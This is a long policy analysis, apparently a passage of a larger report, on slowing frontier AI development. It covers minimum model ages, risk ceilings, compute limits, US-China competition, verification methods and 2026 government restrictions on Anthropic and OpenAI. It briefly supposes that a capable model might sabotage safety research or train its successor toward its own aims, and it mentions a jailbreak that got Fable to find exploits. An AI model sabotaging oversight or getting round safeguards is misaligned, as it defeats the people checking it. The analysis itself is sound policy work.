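A nine-month minimum age is usually longer than one development cycle, so its effect has to be calculated differently. If new models double the speed of research every year, a developer limited to nine-month-old models works at about 59% of the speed it could otherwise reach. The figure is 87% if new models add only 20% a year, and 12.5% if they double research speed every three months. These figures describe the rule's initial effect and don't include the delay it would cause to later models.

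Another reason Lifland and colleagues prefer older models is that a sufficiently capable model might sabotage safety research or train its successor to pursue the model's own aims. Keeping the newest models out of research delays the point at which a model capable of this could try it. It would also give evaluators nine months to study each model before it is used for research.

Inspectors could check compliance from the logs of who used the new model and for what. This is easier than measuring how automated the research is, since any use of the model during the wait needs an explanation. A developer could still avoid the rule in several ways:

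- it could declare training finished, let the clock run, and then add most of the new abilities in an "update";
- it could release a series of small improvements, none of them large enough to count as significant;
- it could use the new model's answers to train an old one that is free to do research;
- it could label capability research as safety work.

A regulator might not need to define exactly when training ends, which one reader of the AI Futures Project's post doubted anyone could do. It could restart the clock whenever tests showed a large gain, and treat an old model as new if it had learned from a new one. The exemption for safety work is harder to police. Giving safety researchers separate chips and accounts would help, though some of their results would also help capability researchers.

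The same reader worried that capabilities would build up inside companies without feedback from real use. This is a serious problem if the rule keeps a model from everyone, but much less so if customers and safety researchers can use it during the wait, as Amodei's proposal allows.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) objects that 14 days is absurdly short. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations away from losing control of its models. Even if no progress happened during the waits, they would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. By the formula above, the delay would be shorter because the old models keep working: 42 days if each model doubles the speed of research, and about eight days if each increases it by 10%. Six waits of 90 days would delay it by 270 days in the first case and 49 in the second.

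He is right about the size of the delay. Anthropic calls its wait a first small step and may lengthen it, so it is better seen as a test of whether a company can keep a new model out of its own research. A wait also gives evaluators time to examine a model before it influences its successor, although two weeks is short compared with the four months Apollo Research has at OpenAI. Häggström demands that Anthropic stop, whatever its rivals do, and criticises Amodei for refusing to adopt the longer waits without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. A law would guarantee this for American competitors but not Chinese ones.

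### A ceiling on assessed risk

Compute and model age are only rough guides to danger, so Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe, and the government would cap that likelihood. Developers would then have a reason to use safer ways of building models, even ones that needed ten times as much compute, and could move quickly when they had strong evidence that the next step was safe.

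One example of a risk ceiling is 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just below this ceiling would still run a risk of about 11% over a year. Five such companies would together run a risk of about 45% over a year, if their risks were independent. To keep the combined risk of five companies to about 1% a year, each would have to stay below roughly 0.017% a month.

No assessor can measure a risk that small. People have already disagreed about a simpler quantity, how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below two and accepted that the true figure might well be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's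 indicators. If the law had set a limit of two, the company's right to continue could have depended on the choice of indicator.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the company's previous report, which relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. Assessors with private access can therefore find weak reasoning and sometimes agree on whether a risk is low, but distinguishing a 0.9% risk from a 1.1% risk would require far more precision.

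A more workable version would require the developer to make a written case that its next step is safe, and let assessors reject a case with serious gaps. Amodei now proposes something similar. According to Parekh, he wants capability thresholds that would block the training or deployment of a model unless safety and security had improved to match. Government or licensed testers could also block internal training, which his June plan didn't clearly cover. (The SAFE AI Act, one of the bills in circulation, also includes limits on capability growth.)

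A developer could evade a risk ceiling by choosing a lenient assessor or by leaving its most worrying project out of the case. Assigning assessors at random and giving them access to internal records would make both harder. But assessors would still need a lot of discretion, which Lifland and colleagues admit makes the tool more vulnerable than the others to an incompetent or malicious government. The tool would also take the longest to build because few people can assess a frontier model.

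### A trigger that redirects research

The Institute for Progress wants to restrict as little as possible until there is evidence of severe risk. Under its version of pacing, experts first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a developer crosses a threshold, the government encourages it to move chips and staff out of that research. The developer would instead use them to spread existing AI, by serving more customers or building new applications, or to make further automation safer, by improving the models or strengthening society's defences.

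The institute doesn't expect this to slow progress below today's rate. It thinks paced research could still be much faster than it is now, as long as leaps like Mythos did not come every day. It also hopes a threshold set in advance could win support from both sides. People who doubt that automation will become dangerous give up little by agreeing to a limit they don't expect anyone to reach.

That bargain depends on a threshold that inspectors can check. Human review would be a better measure than the speed of progress, for which METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 for the same company. A trigger might apply when people had properly examined less than 10% of the AI-written changes to a developer's research code for two quarters in a row. A developer could still avoid the trigger with hurried reviews, so inspectors would have to sample them.

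The institute mentions incentives but does not say how strong they should be. A developer that spends $2 billion a year on the flagged research would owe $1 billion under a 50% levy. If it expects to earn more than that by reaching the market a few months before its rivals, it will pay the levy and continue the research. A tax or subsidy is gentler than a ban and easier to reverse, but it is weakest when competition is most intense. The government could fix this by making the shift compulsory above a second, higher threshold.

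Until someone crosses the threshold, the scheme requires little beyond reporting and inspection. But the institute asks how long policymakers will have to act if capabilities keep growing exponentially. A trigger that merely starts a discussion would waste that time, so the law should also specify the response in advance.

### Benefits delayed, and limits without a need

The most common objection to slowing AI development is that people will wait longer for its benefits. The Institute for Progress takes this objection seriously, pointing to economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. Someone who dies of a disease a month before the cure arrives has been harmed by the delay, and no later benefit makes up for that.

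This objection applies more to some tools than others, and most strongly to a general pause. Compute shares also delay better models, but they make current ones cheaper and more widely available in the meantime. A waiting period need not keep a new model from customers, so a hospital or laboratory could use it from the first day. It would instead delay the following model, by about eight days if each generation speeds up research by 10% and about 45 days if each generation doubles its speed.

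Others argue that the feedback is too weak to need limits. The institute notes that even full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their present rate, if data run short or skills learned on checkable problems don't carry over to messier ones. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it "hard to say exactly how much", ETV Bharat reports. A tenfold cut in research compute would be hard to justify on such uncertain evidence, since it would have the same drawbacks whether the feedback is strong or weak.

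The objection applies much less to a waiting period, because waiting costs little if the feedback is weak. The rule would still need staff to check logs and settle disputes, and a developer might lose some commercial projects that mix product work with research, but these costs are small compared with a frontier developer's spending. If the feedback is strong but proves harmless, the wait costs more without benefiting the public, and a government that adopts the rule accepts that risk.

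The agency could reduce that uncertainty by measuring the feedback directly. A developer could give similar research tasks to matched teams, some using the new model and some the old, and let outside evaluators compare how long they took. This would give an estimate of b/a for each generation, which is more useful than a poll of employees guessing at their own productivity. The agency could leave the wait short if the ratio stayed near 1.1, but would have grounds to lengthen it before the next model was ready if the ratio rose towards 2.

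## Slowing alone or with other countries

An American agency could make American developers wait longer before using new models in research, but Chinese developers would not have to wait. According to Lawfare, Vice-President JD Vance has warned that if America pauses AI development over safety, Americans could find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." This competition objection rests on four premises:

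1. A Chinese lead in AI would be worse than the risks that a slowdown would reduce.
2. The American lead is so short that a useful slowdown would use it up.
3. Chinese developers would keep their present speed while the Americans slowed.
4. The two countries can't slow down together, because neither could check on the other.

### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* imagines China using far better hacking models to erase Americans' savings, knowing that the United States could not retaliate in the same way. These are good reasons to fear a large and lasting Chinese lead, but weaker reasons to fear a gap of a few weeks. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the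 Last War*, an opinion article from April, argues that no single threshold in AI gives a country a decisive advantage.

If development at full speed could end with humans losing control of AI, it matters much less which country gets there first. So this premise depends on the same unknown probability of catastrophe that people disagree about when judging every other tool. The premise also suits companies that don't want regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg telling senators in 2018 that restrictions on technology such as facial recognition would put America behind its Chinese competitors. But the companies' interest in the premise doesn't make it false, and the other premises are easier to test.

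### The size of the lead

Most estimates from 2026 put China's best models six to nine months behind America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. Epoch compares release dates, but American developers often keep their best models in-house for months, so the article's writer adds two months to the lead. The Institute for Progress estimates a lead of about eight months, and Lifland and colleagues estimate four to eight. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, says six to nine, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

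The Cipher Brief puts the American lead at only two to three months. Some test scores also suggest a smaller gap. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites a Stanford report showing that the American lead fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers. Those percentages can't be converted into months, and voters may no longer notice differences that matter a great deal in difficult research.

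How long a lead lasts depends on both countries' speeds. Suppose the lead is L months, and call the present American speed 1. If the United States slows to speed u and China moves at speed c, the lead lasts

L / (c − u) months.

If China continues at normal speed, a seven-month American lead would last seven months if American developers stopped completely and 14 months if they worked at half speed. Waiting periods may use up much less of the lead, depending on how much each generation of models speeds up research. By the arithmetic given earlier, six successive 90-day waits would delay American models by about seven weeks if each generation speeds up research by 10%, and by nine months if each doubles it.

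Cuts in compute are harder for the United States to make alone. A ChinaTalk article cites an estimate that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each halving of American compute would set progress back by roughly three months. A tenfold cut would set it back by about 11 months, which is more than the actual present lead. This is a crude rule, but it suggests that the United States could keep its lead through short waits and moderate compute limits even if it acted alone, but not through a long, severe cut unless China slowed too.

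### How much China depends on American progress

Chinese developers draw heavily on American work. One way they do this is distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. This takes far less compute than developing the same skills independently. In February, Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges with its models that it traced to Chinese companies, including 13 million from MiniMax. ChinaTalk describes a later Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges that targeted software engineering and long tasks.

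Followers also save money by waiting. Companies that sell training data and practice tasks charge the most for new material, and a Chinese developer can buy it months later for much less. Other developers read American research, hear about it from friends or steal it. ChinaTalk's writer estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. The writer attributes about 6.5 months of the difference to distillation, but the evidence for that figure is thin and includes a few experiments by DeepSeek.

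If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped altogether. Given their estimate of the American lead, China would then move at a third to two-thirds of its present speed. They add that American companies can't yet keep out hackers backed by a foreign government, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. Slowing down while urgently improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when AI exceeds human abilities.

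This reply assumes, among other things, that American models stay easy to copy, which may be changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut what distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI reports that testers who try to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. If these safeguards hold, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would slow China less, so a government that counts on both the longer lead and the full slowing effect would count the same months twice.

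The safeguards probably won't stop all copying. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell the conversations as training data. Customers can also still see what a model does when it edits files or runs tests on their computers. This makes coding, the skill that matters most for automated research, one of the hardest to protect.

Lifland and colleagues also assume that the United States could speed up again if China came too close. To do that, it would have to notice China's progress in time. Chinese developers now tend to release their best models quickly, but they could start keeping them secret, as American developers do. A president who had slowed American companies would also have to admit that the policy needed reversing.

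China might slow down by choice, as Lifland and colleagues hope. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* claims that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence and plan to follow closely behind while using AI widely in industry. If that is right, they have little reason either to race ahead during an American pause or to accept limits of their own.

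### What chip controls add

American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment have had a large effect. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States and its suppliers produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China does. But it estimates the advantage in usable compute at only about ten times, because the US government has approved some chip sales to China, smugglers bring in more, foreign factories may be making chips for Chinese front companies, and Chinese developers rent American chips in other countries. According to the institute, the White House says that Kimi K3, then the best Chinese model, was trained on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

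On 16 November the Commerce Department acted against such rentals. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. China threatened countermeasures. Trump suggested letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

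Elbaum doubts that chip controls can preserve the lead while distillation continues. The institute replies that chip controls also limit the gains from distillation, because a developer short of chips can train only small models, which learn less from a large model. It thinks tighter controls, protection against distillation and better security might together extend the lead to more than two years.

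A longer lead over China makes a slowdown safer only if someone is willing to use it. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. If no lead is ever considered enough, chip controls will never make room for pacing. Congress could avoid this by setting a minimum lead in advance. With a seven-month lead and a three-month minimum, American developers would have four months to use for safety work, and the limits on development would loosen if China closed the gap further.

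### What a mutual limit would need

Pacing alone can gain a year or so, by Lifland and colleagues' estimate, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. But an agreement would be harder to keep. Both countries would have to agree on which activities to limit, declare their large data centres, let someone check how the chips were being used, and decide what would follow a violation. Chips would accumulate while the agreement restricted their use, so if it collapsed, the race could resume faster than before.

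Courts and embedded auditors could enforce a limit within one country today. The Institute for Progress expects that an agreement signed now between rival countries would require large-scale inspections or closing data centres. Better verification technology could allow narrower limits, such as a cap on automated research that let hospitals and businesses keep using the same chips.

| Method | What it could show | State of development | Main weakness |
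|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence: satellites, heat sensors, spies, intercepted messages and chip sales records | Where large data centres are and roughly how big they are | Established methods, but not yet organised for this task | Usually reveals little about what the chips compute |
| Meters in data centres | The general type of work, from power use and similar signals | Research | Different uses can look alike |
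| Security features in chips | Proof of certain facts about how a chip was used | Basic versions on sale; stronger ones still research | The owner holds the chip and can tamper with it |
| Re-running a sample of jobs | Whether the jobs match their descriptions | Research | Misses jobs on undeclared chips |
| AI inspectors that read private records, report only whether there was a breach, and then lose their memory | Compliance without exposing secrets | Research | Both sides must trust the inspecting AI |

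Inspectors might be able to use meters to distinguish a long pretraining run from the ordinary running of models for customers, but it would be hard to distinguish that customer use from automated research. A useful agreement would therefore need some way to inspect the work itself.

Re-running a sample of jobs could provide that. Suppose a developer describes 300 research jobs as customer service, and inspectors re-run a random 1% of all jobs. They would catch at least one false job about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). With only 50 false jobs, they would do so about 39% of the time. But this assumes that inspectors have a complete list of jobs. They would still need intelligence agencies to look for secret data centres, just as nuclear accounting needs help to find undeclared plants.

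### A consortium to build the technology

No organisation has the job of making these methods ready for use. The Institute for Progress proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry and funded by government, companies and philanthropists. It would decide what governments need to verify and by when, then pay research teams to develop the methods.

Researchers mainly lack hardware. One advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack can cost more than $3 million, and a good cluster for this work might cost tens of millions. The consortium would therefore arrange shared test sites, with AI companies donating much of the equipment.

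The institute also wants a contest in which teams run small data centres under mock agreements. A team could win a prize by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. This is a sensible way to test technology that a hostile government would try to defeat. The consortium would then build a pilot data centre combining the best methods, and American intelligence agencies would look for ways around them.

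This work would be useful mainly for finding out what fails. If the teams kept cheating successfully, negotiators would learn, before any country had made concessions for a narrow agreement, that they could not yet rely on one.

### Koonin's case against arms control for AI

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Energy Department, doubts that any such programme could support a broad treaty. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he argues that AI has no bottleneck like the materials that nuclear inspectors track. He writes that nobody can tell from outside whether rented chips are training a 70-billion-parameter model or running a weather forecast.

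This is persuasive for a model of that size, but much less so for frontier models, which take far more electricity to train. The Institute for Progress cites a projection that a single training run could draw between 4 and 14 gigawatts by 2030. No one could hide a run that large in a "bedroom", Koonin's example of a possible AI laboratory, though intelligence analysts might still misjudge what a visible data centre is doing.

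His argument gets stronger as training gets cheaper. The institute says that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, much faster than the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2024. Verification could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but probably not prevent it.

Koonin's other main objection is that countries break agreements when keeping them becomes burdensome. He points to climate treaties, whose costs fall on particular industries now while the benefits go to everyone later. He thinks an AI treaty would be even harder to sustain, because a country that held back would also lose military power. He expects that democracies would comply openly while authoritarian states cheated, so a treaty would restrain the wrong side.

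The climate comparison is imperfect because a country that cuts its emissions gets only a small part of the benefit, while a country that avoids losing control of its own AI protects itself first. If China's leaders come to believe in that danger, they will have a selfish reason to accept limits. Until then, Koonin's pessimism about cheating is justified.

He also thinks voters would not give up better medicine and faster growth for long, an objection that applies mainly to a general pause.

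Koonin would still require frontier developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and would let a government body read them in confidence and require changes. Internationally, he favours narrow agreements on autonomous weapons, on AI that helps design biological or chemical weapons, and on attacks against the systems that control nuclear weapons. He chose these partly because he thinks they are easier to verify. That is doubtful for autonomous weapons, because it is much easier for an inspector to count large data centres than to establish whether a soldier or a program chose a target.

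### What the US-China dialogue has produced

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. If agents like OpenAI's broke into a Chinese power company, the American government could use the channel to quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking how the text defines an incident and who would answer at each end.

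By mid-November the channel was not yet working, and senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would help both countries without requiring either to trust the other.

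Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. Xi called for closer coordination on safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters the two had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Trump also said he wanted "reasonable" regulation that would not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

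None of these announcements limits how fast either country develops AI, and none sets up inspections or a shared way to measure progress. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The Institute for Progress would instead use the dialogue for preparation. The two governments would compare guidelines for automated research and discuss which verification methods each might accept. Neither side would be committing to a slowdown, and American researchers would learn which methods are worth building.

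### What is worth building without an agreement

Research on verification does well on all five of the institute's criteria for a tool that isn't excessive. It restricts nobody, costs little by industry standards, and has domestic uses. For instance, American developers could prove to one another that they had kept dangerous virology data out of their training runs without revealing the rest of their data. An American regulator could also use verification technology to check compute limits while placing fewer people inside each company.

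Better intelligence on Chinese data centres also passes, because it places no burden on American customers and would help the government judge how much of its lead remained. The case for a register of advanced chips is less clear-cut. It would help officials find smuggled chips, and if chips could prove their location, the government might safely allow more exports to allies. But it would also show officials who owns a great deal of computing power, and a later government might want chips that it could switch off as well as locate. Congress could reduce that danger by forbidding remote shutdown in the law that created the register.

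Compulsory monitoring inside commercial data centres is much harder to justify before there is an agreement to verify. Cloud companies rent the same chips to AI developers, hospitals, banks and newspapers, so a meter on the whole building would reveal little about any one customer. Re-running a hospital's job could require a copy of its patients' scans, unless the hardware kept them encrypted throughout. The institute wants methods that protect such data, but they are not mature. A new monitoring device would give hackers another way in. Foreign customers might go elsewhere, as they did when the US government wanted to hold keys to the Clipper chip.

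A reporting rule could spare most customers by covering only those who rent very large numbers of chips. With a threshold of 10,000 chips, a cloud company would report who its largest customers were and how much they used, and would not report a hospital renting 50. But if training keeps getting ten times more efficient each year, officials would have to lower the threshold to 1,000 after one year, 100 after two and 10 after three to keep covering equally capable models. The hospital would then be reported too. Any law that allows such monitoring should therefore fix the lowest threshold officials may use, even though some dangerous models will eventually be trained with fewer chips than that.

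## Limits on the government's own power

Congress can set a fixed minimum threshold to stop officials from stretching a power. Officials faced few such limits in June 2026, when the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market worldwide with a single letter. Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, and OpenAI agreed. Both restrictions ended within weeks, but officials had not published a test that either model had to pass.

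### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos, which has fewer, went to a small group of trusted partners who use it to find and repair security flaws. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and that the order came after a 24-hour scramble.

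The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It forbade the company to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

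Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but government testers could have checked it quickly.

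On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. His department had assessed the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands and now considered the safeguards adequate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and computing power.

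The order hurt American allies too. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* describes European politicians renewing their calls for AI systems that Washington can't switch off. Defenders had to stop using Mythos to repair their networks, while attackers could keep using whatever other models they had.

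### The request to OpenAI

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy wanted OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners at first. The US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to Nolan, officials had concluded that GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that led to the Anthropic order.

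OpenAI complied the next day. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations were approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them. The general release followed on 9 July, after technical tests and talks with the White House.

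Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official denied having approved the release, saying that companies don't need permission. If they don't, OpenAI could lawfully have ignored the request, but it had just watched a competitor lose its best products for two weeks. By complying, OpenAI also gave up any chance of a court ruling, since there was no order for a judge to review.

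Trump's 2 June order on voluntary testing had set out a milder approach. It set the government's early access to new models at up to 30 days and said that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. Center for American Progress calls what followed a stark contradiction. It wasn't quite a legal contradiction, because the clause limits only its own section and leaves officials free to look for a licensing power elsewhere. Companies still had good reason to feel misled. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic had given the government a preview and worked with it to reduce the risks before the Commerce Department acted.

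### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department sends such letters fairly often, usually to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

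Lutnick's letter cited a regulation on exports to military intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve a nurse in France. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed that law's requirements for public notice and consultation between agencies.

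It is also unclear whether using a model is an export. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer, not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

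The government could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse-engineering a program from its compiled code, which is also possible but isn't covered by the rules on foreigners in the United States. The comparison understates the danger of distillation, since Anthropic has traced millions of suspicious exchanges to Chinese companies. Still, that danger would justify restricting suspicious customers and heavy use rather than banning every foreigner.

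Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the order a week later. Courts often dismiss a case once the disputed order is lifted, so a short restriction can end without a ruling even if it was unlawful. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies. A company must therefore argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

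### Other powers the government already has

The legal memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that the president could not build a full licensing system for AI without a new law, but that several existing laws could support parts of one. The most flexible is the Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War to direct industry towards national defence. When the memo appeared, the Act was due to expire in September 2025, so using it now depends on whether Congress has renewed it.

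| Power | Possible use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: information | Demand reports on training, security and test results | Officials have mostly used it for one-off industry surveys |
| Defense Production Act: voluntary agreements | Protect developers from antitrust suits if they agree on a pace | Companies must consent |
| Defense Production Act: allocation | Steer scarce chips to developers that meet conditions | Unused since the Cold War |
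| Export controls | License exports of chips and model weights | Generally don't cover openly published models |
| Emergency economic powers | Restrict dealings with foreigners | Can't block "informational materials" |
| Consumer protection law | Punish unfair or deceptive conduct | Usually applies after the fact |
| Conditions on federal money | Require tests or security measures | Only binds those who want the money |

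Of these, the provision on voluntary agreements is best suited to pacing. Developers might want to slow down together but fear that a court would treat their agreement as an illegal cartel. If the president approved the agreement, they could use that approval as a defence. The president could also use the allocation power to force a slowdown, since a developer without enough chips can't train a frontier model. But that would mean restricting a technology under a law that Congress wrote mainly to increase production.

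The government can also exclude a company from its supply chain. Early in 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the department used its models. No American company had received the label before. According to Lawfare, officials said they feared that undisclosed restrictions in the models could endanger troops. The law required consultation, a written finding and notice to Congress, but Lawfare notes that only three days passed between Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's meeting with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and the formal designation. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's action. On 8 April an appeals court refused to pause a similar designation under a different law, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Amicus Brief Blasting Illegal Federal Actions Against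 Anthropic* (2026).

### The case for speed and secrecy

Officials had serious reasons to act quickly in June. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. If Amazon's technique had removed Fable's safeguards entirely, anyone could have used those skills. The people who received Amazon's warning could not be sure it described a minor bypass, and waiting for a thorough analysis would have given attackers more time.

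Acting before tests are finished can be right even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a jailbreak is serious, a serious one causes 100 units of harm a day, taking the model offline causes 5 units a day, and testers need three days to determine whether the jailbreak is serious. Leaving the model online during the tests causes 0.1 × 100 × 3 = 30 units of harm on average, while taking it offline causes 5 × 3 = 15. But if the tests find nothing serious and the government keeps the model offline for another 15 days, the delay causes 75 more units of harm for no benefit. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an emergency that justifies an immediate order may not justify a long one.

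Officials also have reasons for secrecy. A public explanation of a jailbreak could teach people how to use it, and disclosing some warnings would ruin the work of the spies who supplied them. When the Commerce Department restricts chip sales to a Chinese buyer, a private letter can avoid alerting other buyers who might stock up. These are much weaker reasons for keeping the details from the developer, which has to fix the problem. The government can remove anything that would identify a spy, give the developer the evidence in confidence, and publish a summary once the flaw is fixed.

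### Presidential regulation and unwritten rules

*Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) describes how presidents of both parties increasingly regulate the economy using their own powers, without clear direction from Congress. Courts review such actions less strictly than ordinary agency rules, and presidents can skip steps such as public comment. One example in the paper is the Biden administration's reporting requirement for AI developers. Meyer and Sitaraman expect more such regulation because Congress is gridlocked and courts have made ordinary rulemaking harder. The June order isn't a pure case of presidential regulation, because a cabinet secretary issued it using powers over exports, but Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the description to both that order and the GPT-5.6 request.

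Defenders of presidential power can argue that voters chose the president. Meyer and Sitaraman answer, according to Jotwell's review of their article, that a president acting alone decides which experts and interest groups to hear, while a law reflects compromise among representatives from the whole country. They also consider policies made by a president alone less stable. In June, the government required a licence for Fable ten days after disclaiming mandatory licensing, then dropped the requirement 18 days later.

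The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that companies now have duties while the government's role is undefined. Nobody knows which agency judges whether a developer has kept its promises, or what counts as breaking them. Emil Michael, vice-chair of the White House task force on AI, has said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". Under such a threat, companies may not be free to refuse a voluntary agreement. Cato also fears that a president could use safety as an excuse to punish a company whose chatbot he considers politically biased.

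Cato goes too far when it says companies can't turn to the courts because officials needn't publish their reasons. Anthropic won a temporary order in the supply chain case, though under a different law. But a company may be afraid to sue the officials who will review its next model. PYMNTS reports that an adviser to several frontier developers told Politico the developers seem to be "walking on eggshells" around the White House. By late June, executives who had supported Trump's promise to leave AI alone were asking for formal rules, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

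In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the government to take more control of frontier AI whatever its critics say. Unlike encryption in the 1990s, he argues, AI depends on infrastructure that a government can control. Under the June executive order, the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, helps decide which models the government should review. Leicht expects that officials who see a model weeks before the public will rarely need to ban it, because they can delay it by taking longer over the tests and asking for another meeting.

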